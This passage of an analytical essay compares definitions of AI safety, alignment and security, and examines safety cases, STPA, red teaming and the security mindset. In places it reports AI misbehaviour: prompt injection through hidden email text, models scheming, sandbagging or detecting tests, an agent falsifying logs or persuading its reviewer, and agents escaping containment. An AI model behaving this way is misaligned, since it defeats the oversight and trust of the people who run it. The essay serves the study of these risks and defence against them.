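Dobbe mainly objects to two entries in the report's glossary. The entry for safety describes "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and the entry for a system covers models, user interfaces and content filters but leaves out the people who use them. Dobbe replies that in system safety engineering, safety is a property of everything that acts together, including operators, work instructions and the organisation in charge. Engineers first decide what must not happen where the system is used, then work out what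 each part must do. So nobody can establish the safety of a model on its own, and Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay by a software engineer, makes the same point about a computer disk. A system that keeps a hospital's patient records only on that disk is unsafe, but the same disk can be part of a safe system if the records are copied across three distant data centres and checked regularly.

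Dobbe thinks the report confuses safety with reliability, a mistake that Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, has spent much of her career correcting. A reliable part does its job consistently, but it can still be dangerous, as the face-recognition system shows. Aviation can tolerate unreliable weather forecasts because airlines update them with live measurements and train pilots for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast rarely causes an accident.

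The error also affects who gets the blame. The report discusses harm that users did not intend. Dobbe objects that it is unfair to describe the problem in terms of users' intentions, because developers, unlike ordinary users, can foresee many of these malfunctions once they know about them.

Whether a safe general-purpose model is a contradiction depends partly on what "safe" means. If the word applies only to whole systems, then no model can be called safe, whatever experiments show. But Dobbe also makes the empirical claim that a model's properties reveal little about the harm it will do in use. This is probably true of the office assistant, where the harm depended almost entirely on what the company had connected it to.

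The argument that safety depends on where a model is used is less convincing for a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, since that ability is dangerous in almost any setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends filtering that information out of training data. For models that anyone can download, it calls careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The effect of filtering is part of the model itself, so it remains wherever the model is used.

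Dobbe's practical advice is more moderate than the slogan. Asked whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, Dobbe answers "in some ways, yes", and suggests building simpler models or using something else in many safety-critical settings. Dobbe also welcomes the report's statement that system safety approaches are needed.

Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote the paper on concept creep, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Engineers could use this definition without ruling out general-purpose AI from the start. Habli explains that "use" includes the setting, such as the hospital scanner that feeds an AI its images or the staff shortage that makes doctors rely on it. "Caused" includes indirect effects, as when an AI advises a clinician who makes the final decision.

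Habli's definition differs from the others mainly in the word "unacceptable". Engineers can at least try to estimate a risk, but whether people should accept it is a social question. Habli wants to know who bears the risk and what they get in return, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part in the decision. By this definition, a general-purpose model could be part of a safe system, but that would be very hard to show because developers often deliberately avoid saying what the model is for.

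Safety engineers disagree about acceptable risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) shares Dobbe's view that safety claims mean nothing without a context of use, but it sets a stricter standard than Habli. It defines a safety claim as a claim that a system will avoid losses in every state its designers have foreseen. It classes keeping the probability of loss below some tolerable level as risk management. An engineer who followed Habli might approve the driverless car if crashes were rare enough and the public agreed, but one who followed *Unsafe at any AUC* would still want to find the conditions that led to each foreseeable crash and change the design to remove them.

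### How alignment researchers reply

Many alignment researchers already agree with Khlaaf that alignment isn't enough to make a system safe. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which Krueger co-wrote, uses Christiano's definition of alignment and Leveson's definition of safety. It notes that alignment can make a system safer, or more dangerous if the developer wants a dangerous system, and that aligning a system with its developer leaves out everyone who disagrees with them.

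In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger adds that nobody can yet reliably tell whether an attempt at alignment has worked. He also worries that AI systems might faithfully serve companies that care about profit and not people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even agents trained for alignment can cause harm together, and that rare failures add up across a society.

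Dobbe's complaint about reliability has a counterpart inside alignment research. According to *The problem with the word alignment*, many mainstream AI researchers apply the word to work that makes models do their tasks more reliably. People who worry about AI taking over reject this as ordinary product development under a safer-sounding name. Safety engineers and the people most worried about extinction therefore make similar objections, although they favor different alternatives.

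Another reply is that Khlaaf defines alignment too narrowly. *Don't call it AI alignment* describes alignment as getting highly capable systems to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". A manufacturer doesn't want its cars to make vans brake hard, so by this definition the car that pulled out too soon was misaligned. Khlaaf denies that alignment is a part of safety, but *Beyond Safe and Ethical AI Agents* (2025) lists safety as one of the aims of alignment, along with effectiveness, morality, legality and the user's intent.

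Many researchers define alignment in terms of safety constraints. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, found 32 papers that do so. A typical example is a model that refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it.

The broad definition answers Khlaaf's logic, since a car that does everything its creators want, including not endangering anyone, is safe if they want the right things. But it doesn't help the creators find out about the van. Somebody still has to work out who could get hurt and how, which is the work Khlaaf accuses AI developers of skipping. The review gives her suspicion some support, since it found that researchers often inherit their safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether the standards are valid or suit the people affected. The broad definition also fails on the face-recognition case, because the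 creators or operators there want the wrong things. Appealing to human values in general would exclude that case, but then someone has to choose whose values count.

The broad definition hasn't been universally adopted either. According to the Singapore document, scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so current research concentrates on behaviour. The document adds that, in practice, much of the field defines its aim as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". That definition is nearly the same as Khlaaf's first premise, so the premise describes much of the field in 2026, though not all of it.

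The reply engineers should take most seriously is that an operational design domain suits a component that stays within the limits they set. A car that follows its route planner has no incentive to leave the highway. But suppose an agent is rewarded for arriving early and can edit the weather log used to decide whether the car may drive. It might record clear skies in a snowstorm to get around the domain's limits, even though engineers had specified those limits correctly.

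Some of this is already a practical problem. In the Singapore document, Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors stress that agents differ from earlier AI models because they act directly on the systems they connect to. They also warn that a model that can detect when it is being tested may appear less capable of harm than it is. Safety engineers don't face this problem when they test a brake pad. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, and what it will not do on its own in conditions nobody tested. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that listing possible harms in advance gets harder as systems gain autonomy.

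Narrowing what an AI may do also does not work for people who want a very powerful one. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about an AI strong enough to end the period in which other AI systems could destroy the world. Developers can already build systems too weak to do that, so the difficulty is to build one that is "safe and relevant". Dobbe's advice to choose simpler models is sensible for a hospital, but it does not protect the hospital from a powerful agent that somebody else has built.

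Safety engineers' systems have always contained people, who have goals, take shortcuts and sometimes falsify logs, so it is an exaggeration to say that these engineers only know about passive parts. Leveson's account of the discipline, which Dobbe quotes, includes the interests and attitudes of managers, designers and operators. Khlaaf wants assessors to use the domain to explore how an AI system "can escape its designated safety envelope", and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* takes safety-critical engineering as its model.

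Engineers lack a good way to estimate how likely a capable agent is to escape. They have long experience of how pilots and plant operators behave, and people change slowly, but they have only a few years' experience of AI agents, whose models developers replace every few months. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but alignment researchers have it too.

### A definition for everyone

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) seeks a definition that belongs to none of these groups. Under its proposed "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as work on AI that escapes human control. It leaves out some related subjects, such as whether an authority that uses AI is legitimate, justice for people whom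 AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to help people flourish.

Most researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many work with a narrower one. They judge each candidate definition by whether it explains why the recognised parts of the field belong together, and by whether using it would reduce the harm AI does.

One narrower view limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find signs of this view in several places, including the emphasis on long-term risks in the 2021 list of problems by Hendrycks and colleagues. They object first that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and that these experiments apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.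 Some predicted catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democracy, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

They also think the catastrophic view works as gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that connected its results to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety. People who make that connection tend to hold the view already. A developer could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products it sells now. A comment on *Don't call it AI alignment* asks whether people would call an AI safe if it were certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year.

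The other view they reject is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. If this only meant that both fields try to prevent harm, it would be the same as their own definition. To differ, it has to mean that work counts as AI safety only if it uses engineers' methods. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. It would also risk neglecting harm from autonomous agents, which they think has no parallel in traditional safety engineering.

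This second case is weaker, partly because it is hard to find anyone who holds the view so strictly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite earlier papers by Khlaaf and Dobbe among those that link AI safety with safety engineering, but acknowledge that some writers only want to borrow lessons from it. In later papers, Khlaaf and Dobbe are open to a range of methods. Khlaaf expects specialists in policy, security and law to join in risk assessments, and Dobbe's complaint is that AI safety is too technical.

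To argue that the Safety Conception would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The one that follows their definition funds projects according to how much harm each should prevent, and the other two choose the same way from a restricted set of projects. A community that chooses well will do at least as well with more projects to choose from. But real funders choose badly, and a wide definition doesn't help them compare a biased hiring tool with a small chance of extinction. A narrower field might protect neglected work that would lose out in an open competition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risks would keep its priority if it deserved it, but they suspect it doesn't. People who think it does have some reason to want a separate field.

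Their practical proposals don't depend on this comparison. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Both proposals could be tested in practice.

### Facts, definitions and authority

Some of these claims are about the world, and others are about how to use a word. People in the dispute often defend one kind as if it were the other.

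| Claim | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do what its operator intends and still harm people | Fact | One clear case, such as accurate face recognition used for persecution |
| Alignment means meeting somebody's intent | Fact about usage, true of only part of the field | A larger survey of how researchers use the word |
| Only whole systems can be safe | Definition | Nothing; people can only find it useful or not |
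| A model's properties reveal little about harm in use | Fact, true of some harms and not others | Following one model through many uses |
| Engineers' methods fail on agents that pursue goals | Fact, still open | Applying the methods to such agents and recording what they miss |
| AI safety is all work that aims to prevent harm from AI | Proposal | Whether communities organised this way prevent more harm |

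How safety is defined also affects who has to be asked whether a model is safe. If safety means that a model behaves as its developer intends, the developer is the best judge, because it knows what it intended and has access to the model. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which draws on Khlaaf, argues that talk of controlling misaligned AI to protect human survival helps developers evade accountability. Such talk can have that effect, but it doesn't always. Krueger is deeply worried about extinction, and he tells readers not to believe developers who call their models aligned unless they give strong justification, which he thinks they are unwilling or unable to do.

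If safety is a property of whole systems, developers need people who know how to study hospitals, offices and roads, and Dobbe ends by calling for investment in a discipline of system safety. Under Habli's definition, engineers estimate the risks but the people who bear them make the final judgement, so engineers have less authority than the definition could have given them. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, philosophers can also work on AI safety. They say an engineering definition would exclude some projects, including a paper on AI risk that Kirk-Giannini co-wrote.

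None of this makes the definitions wrong, and in one case the argument goes against the publisher's interests. Khlaaf's paper was published by Trail of Bits, a New York security company that describes its specialities in the paper as including threat modelling, the practice of working out how attackers might get at a system. Khlaaf argues in the paper that threat modelling is generally unsuited to measuring the harm an AI system may do, and that safety assessments should often absorb it. The company was therefore probably not trying only to expand the role of its own trade.

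## What happens when one group borrows another's methods?

AI developers began borrowing methods from safety and security engineers before anyone agreed on what AI safety means. They took the safety case from safety engineers and red teaming from security engineers, and some alignment researchers adopted what security engineers call the security mindset. Adoption of another method, STPA, is at an earlier stage, and outsiders are recommending it to developers. A borrowed method may work as a boundary object, which each group uses in its own way. It may also give its new users a reputation that earlier users earned by doing something rather different.

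### How a safety case works

A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led the British nuclear industry to adopt safety cases in 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move away from rules that spell out each safeguard. Instead, the regulator sets a goal, and the people who build and run the plant have to argue that they have met it. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

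A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. After the leak, the company with the office assistant might write a very small one:

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | When it answers suppliers' emails, the assistant will not send customer records outside the company unless a member of staff approves |
| Argument | Records can leave by only two routes, email and shared files. A separate filter holds every email that contains records, and the assistant cannot share files |
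| Evidence | The filter held all 600 test emails; the account settings show no file-sharing rights |

The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the assistant can also send calendar invitations with long notes, which gives the records a third way out. The 600 tests are still good evidence about email, but the claim is false, and a reader can see why because the argument lists only two routes. If the company had put only its test results under its claim, readers would have had no list of routes to check.

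If the filter missed 0.5% of such emails, it would have a 5% chance of passing 600 tests in a row (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the company can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 0.5%, provided the test emails resemble future ones. With 40 such emails a week, a miss rate of 0.5% would still let one through about every five weeks.

Aircraft engineers work to much stricter limits. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, give the example of a critical failure rate below one in a billion per hour. By the same arithmetic, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on knowing how the software works, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

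### What changed when alignment researchers took it up

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to write and share safety cases, and on governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. The UK government's AI institute, AISI, made safety cases a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Researchers then drafted sample arguments. One type is that a model isn't good enough at something dangerous, such as hacking, to cause a disaster. Another is that the safeguards around a model would hold even if it were trying to cause harm.

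*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that these researchers kept the method's name but lost much of the method. In it, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, all at York, object to how the researchers define hazards. An influential 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Safety engineers already count a wrong goal as a hazard. Feakins and his co-authors ask whether, under this definition, it would become one only once the expected damage reached billions of dollars, and who would decide.

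They also found a sample case that made the same mistake as the calendar example. It claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and put evidence directly beneath the claim, with no argument connecting the two.

Their most important complaint is that most of the AI work starts with a finished model, which is tested for dangerous behaviour to decide whether it is safe to release. In other industries the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and passing flight tests is only one part of the argument for their safety. An AI developer working this way would have to record, for instance, why it left material on biological weapons in the training data, or why it chose a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

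This matters because alignment researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in nuclear power and aviation. If the researchers don't use those industries' techniques, that record is little evidence for their own safety cases. The York paper proposes keeping the tests and building a fuller case around them.

Their worked example shows how hard this is. They cite a result reported by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 cases in every 10,000 opportunities. The engineers' format makes someone responsible for accepting that risk but doesn't provide a better way to reduce it.

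### System boundaries and confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby worry more about what the safety case covers. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing a system's surroundings to assembling the final case. In their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its software met its specification. The failures came earlier, when people got the requirements wrong. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

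Bloomfield and Rushby, like Dobbe, count the people and organisations that use a system as part of it. If they are right, a developer that examines only its model is not assessing the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby also want a safety case to give separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident its assessors can be in that answer. For example, a developer might estimate that its model fails once in a million uses but have little reason to trust the estimate.

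When engineers cannot have much confidence in a component, they put a more trustworthy one around it, such as a simple guard that checks each action. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this in the company and national frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby likened to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

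In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and tell researchers to stop trying and instead engineer systems that use AI safely. This is what Gieryn described as expansionist boundary-work, because it replaces a problem that belongs to alignment researchers with one that belongs to systems engineers. They also call the focus on existential risk a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture.

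Their technical argument is strong for a system with a narrow job, but they admit it gets weaker as the AI does more of the work. When a model writes software or does research, a correct result is hard to define, so the guard may itself have to be an AI. They also assumed in October 2025 that human-level AI was remote and that the urgent harms would come from systems only a little more powerful than those available then. Within a year OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on a famous problem in mathematics, so those assumptions are no longer a safe basis for setting priorities.

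Habli and colleagues are more accommodating. They call the work on frontier safety cases essential, but want it to be one branch of a larger case. Their "BIG argument" (for balanced, integrated and grounded) has separate branches for ethics, the whole system in use, single-purpose models and general-purpose models. They point out that claims about what a model can do usually rely on unstated assumptions about society. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon causes harm only if somebody has the intention and the materials, so a safety case should state those assumptions too.

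In Abbott's terms, this would settle the dispute by subordination. Alignment researchers would keep their tests and continue to judge the models, while safety engineers would decide how those judgements fit into the overall safety case. An arrangement like this seems necessary for a hospital to use a general-purpose model, because neither the developer nor the hospital knows enough to write the whole case. It is less obviously right for an experimental agent that has escaped from the developer's computers, because nobody has yet chosen a use for it.

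Safety cases, from which alignment researchers borrowed some of their authority, are also less proven than the engineers' criticism suggests. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make regulation more effective, and that industries have mostly adopted them because they look sensible. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Some alignment researchers have similar doubts. Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, and would rather they focused on collecting evidence.

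### OpenAI's version

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, mainly because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

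The Chinese journalist 卜 reported the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Each case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company has to be ready to pause all training that depends on that case.

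This answers some of the engineers' criticisms. OpenAI has moved the safety case earlier, from release to training, which is closer to what the York authors wanted. The dissenting report resembles a practice Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, in which reviewers write their doubts into the case and its authors must refute each one or openly accept the risk.

By November, safety cases were part of a wider scheme that OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once a model leaves containment, the company relies more on alignment, along with filters and monitoring.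 If one layer fails, another is meant to prevent the damage, limit it or raise the alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby could not find this kind of layered defence in any framework a year earlier.

Layered safeguards help less if they fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a million, but if the same trick defeats all of them, they will miss one in 100. A safety case for a layered system therefore needs an argument that the layers fail for different reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers find this very hard to show even for ordinary software.

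The larger difference is who decides. In the British system that the method comes from, a regulator sets the goal. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company chooses the goal, writes the case and appoints the people who can veto it. Its internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at AISI, co-led OpenAI's safety case programme until the company dismissed her and two colleagues that autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the organisation. As former employees who dispute their dismissal, they are not neutral, but they agree with the engineering tradition on the need for outside auditors.

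OpenAI says openly that its safety cases fall short of aviation's, so it borrows less of aviation's authority than it could. These safety cases would become boundary objects if alignment researchers, engineers and auditors could all read the same case and challenge it in their own terms. The clearest sign of this would be a training run that stopped because an outsider had found a flaw in its safety case.

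### Looking for unsafe commands

A safety case is only as good as its list of hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of making that list. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one such way, developed by Nancy Leveson for systems that can cause accidents even when no part has broken. Engineers use it for aircraft, cars and railways.

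The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what commands what, including people and teams as well as software. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if it is not given, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early or late, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen.

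A staff member who can block the office assistant's outgoing emails might fail to block a stolen customer list, or might block an urgent warning about a faulty product. She might act after the email has gone, or lift the block after an hour, while the hostile message is still in the inbox for the assistant to read again. When the analysts ask why she failed to block the list, they may find that she approves 200 emails a day and that her manager measures her speed, facts that testing the model would never reveal.

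Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case, in which an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research inside an AI company and must not send out confidential code. The analysis found technical causes of failure, such as nobody checking that a safeguard has worked. But it also found that staff might delay shutting the agent down because of competitive pressure, that security staff might lack the authority to overrule research managers, and that the agent might win over the person reviewing its work.

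These dangers are plausible, and the original sketch had not spelled them out, though it had not tried to be exhaustive. Mylius did not compare STPA with another method or with a group of experts thinking hard, so the study shows that STPA can find dangers like these, but not how many of them a good workshop would have missed. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service, and found defects. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

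The method also changed slightly when it was borrowed. STPA starts by identifying the losses that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable, and all the losses in this demonstration were the AI company's own, such as its secrets, reputation and money. Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses. The word "control" also causes confusion, because in STPA it means any command or constraint, while alignment researchers use "AI control" for safeguards that would work even against a model trying to defeat them.

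One of OpenAI's September rules fits STPA well, whether or not anybody there used the method. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. This works when nobody gives the command to pause, even if the person who should give it is under pressure to carry on. Too few AI developers use STPA for it to have become a boundary object or to have lent them much authority. Its diagrams look suited to being a boundary object, because a security engineer and a research manager could both find their own roles in them.

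### Red teaming

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a red team played the enemy. Security engineers adopted it for a test with a target, an attacker with known resources, and rules. A red team at the company with the office assistant might get two weeks to steal the customer list, starting with only an outside email address and with orders to leave the payroll system alone. At the end, the team either has the list or doesn't, and the defenders learn whether they noticed the attack.

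AI researchers use the term "red teaming" much more loosely than security engineers do. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attempts by paid participants to get a language model to say something harmful in open-ended conversation. The participants were attacking the model in a sense, but they weren't imitating any particular opponent, and "harmful" covered everything from offensive language to help with crimes. Such work is useful for finding bad answers and training the model not to give them. But if 1,000 people fail to get a recipe for a poison, it is hard to know whether a chemist with a month to try would fail too.

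In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared published red-teaming exercises and found that they differed in purpose, what the testers examined, who the testers were and what happened to the results. The purpose was often vague. The researchers concluded that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

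Practitioners reply that the looseness is partly deliberate. A test that looked only for attackers would miss a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to harm himself. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a procedure in which the user may be an attacker or an ordinary person. But they keep much of the security discipline. They start from what the product can do and what damage could follow, and they distinguish red teaming from running a model through a standard set of questions. They also found an outdated component in a video-processing application, a weakness that prompting the model alone would not have revealed.

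This answers Feffer's complaint about vagueness for teams that work like Microsoft's. It doesn't help someone reading a company announcement that mentions "extensive red teaming" without giving details, since the phrase could describe a month-long attack by professionals or an afternoon with some volunteers.

Red teaming is therefore the clearest boundary object among these borrowed methods. Security engineers, alignment researchers and people who study discrimination can all do something called red teaming and get findings they value. The name also lends authority with very little effort, because the public associates it with professional attackers. If an announcement named the target, the attacker's time and resources, and the changes that followed, its authority would come from the results instead of the name.

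Some AI developers have returned to something like the original exercise. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the barriers around its research systems. This exercise has a definite target and a definite attacker, one the company has to worry about, which was seldom true of volunteers trying to make a chatbot swear. It still depends on the models performing at full ability, and a model with a goal of escaping later might have reason to underperform.

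### The security mindset

The most contested borrowing is a way of thinking that Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, described in *The Security Mindset* (2008). His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the manufacturer mailed the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could send ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. He explained that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

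Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applied the security mindset to alignment. His 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* distinguishes it from imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. A paranoid designer protects a file of passwords by locking it away, while a designer with the security mindset stores only scrambled versions that nobody can readily turn back into passwords, so the system no longer depends on the lock. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to reduce their assumptions in the same way, because a powerful system searching for ways to achieve its goal will try possibilities they never considered and may find any assumption that is false.

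Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that security is hard because intelligent opponents are always looking for flaws, whereas training a model involves no opponent at the start. In his view, a model that works against its developers exists only if training has already gone wrong. He also thought that intuitions from security transfer badly to neural networks, which keep working after kinds of tampering that would break ordinary software.

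The two disagree less than it seems about what to build. Yudkowsky has also argued that designers should never create a system that looks for ways to hurt them and then rely on being able to stop it. The two disagree mainly about how easily ordinary training produces such a system by accident.

Pope makes a good argument against treating every untrained network as a future enemy. But flaws can matter even without an enemy, as when a model in training exploits the network that scores it. Researchers can measure how strongly training pushes a model to do this, and the strength probably differs a lot between training methods. After release, some users are real adversaries. Since the summer of 2026, developers have also had to allow for agents that work around their containment, whatever in training caused this. The security mindset is clearly right for building containment, but whether it is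 the best guide to training the models is still an open question.

The security mindset is an awkward source of authority. Schneier thought it much harder to teach than technical skills, and one character in Yudkowsky's dialogue never quite learns it. An expert who says that critics lack the security mindset may be right, but the critics cannot check, and the remark excludes them much as Edinburgh's anatomists excluded the phrenologists by saying that only specialists could judge. Security engineers usually avoid this problem by demonstrating the attack. Schneier didn't need his friend to share his outlook, because anyone could see that the card had no box for the recipient's consent.

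## When does a model's bad behaviour count as a security flaw?

Someone who can demonstrate an attack on an AI model still has to find a team that will deal with it. Software companies have people who receive reports of security flaws, judge how serious they are, fix them and sometimes pay the finder. If a model's bad behaviour counts as a security flaw, those people handle it under their own rules. Otherwise, the report may go to a safety team or a feedback form, or nobody may deal with it.

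Experts mostly use two tests to decide whether bad behaviour is a security matter or a safety matter. Under the attacker test, it is a security matter if somebody set out to cause it, and a safety matter otherwise. Under the protection test, security work protects the system from outside harm, while safety work prevents the system from harming people or its surroundings.

### Sorting by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) favour the attacker test. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and keep its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Misaligned goals are therefore a safety problem, while jailbreaks and prompt injections are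 security problems.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number that anybody can calculate from the text. If noise changes a letter, the number Bob calculates will almost certainly differ from the one he received. But a checksum doesn't stop Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and attaches a new checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

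In both cases, Alice wants Bob to notice that the message has changed. Only the cause of the change differs, and that decides which tool she needs. This is a good argument for the attacker test, because engineers who forget about Eve will choose the checksum.

The attacker test depends on a person's intent, so it can classify the same flaw in a model in two different ways. Suppose a confused customer emails the office assistant, "Please send me everything you have on the Hendersons," and it sends a stranger's account history. The customer didn't intend an attack, but the request worked because the assistant follows instructions in incoming email, which is the same weakness the thief exploited with white text. By the attacker test, the company has a safety problem in the customer's case and a security problem in the thief's, although one repair might fix both.

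Lin and colleagues partly recognise this. They describe a model's excessive trust in its inputs as an alignment problem that makes prompt injection easier. Their summary of chatbot risks also lists avoiding harmful instructions under safety and defending against jailbreaks under security. Whether a model that gives out a poison recipe has a safety or a security problem therefore depends on whether the user asked plainly or used a trick.

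### Average losses and worst cases

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare safety and security by what they protect, what threats they expect, how they frame problems, and how governments and courts treat them. They want risk managers to cover both fields and care little which work goes under which name.

Critics say that jailbreaks hardly matter, because a model tricked into explaining how to build a bomb tends to give naive and impractical instructions. Judged by harm to the outside world, that was a reasonable view of the models of 2024. But a security engineer can reply that the refusals are part of the system, and that an attacker has broken them. Qi and colleagues think it is worth studying how to protect refusals even when the answers are harmless, since later models will have more dangerous things to refuse, an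 argument that has held up well.

They also explain why the two fields can disagree about whether a defence works. If nobody is attacking, the mix of inputs stays fairly stable, so engineers can reduce the average loss. Write *d* for a design, *x* for an input, *p*(*x*) for how often that input turns up in ordinary use, and *L*(*d*, *x*) for the loss it causes:

> Average case: choose *d* to minimise the sum of *p*(*x*) × *L*(*d*, *x*) over all inputs *x*.

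An attacker chooses the input, so the ordinary frequencies no longer help. If *A* is the set of inputs that the attacker can send, the problem becomes:

> Worst case: choose *d* to minimise the largest *L*(*d*, *x*) for any *x* in *A*.

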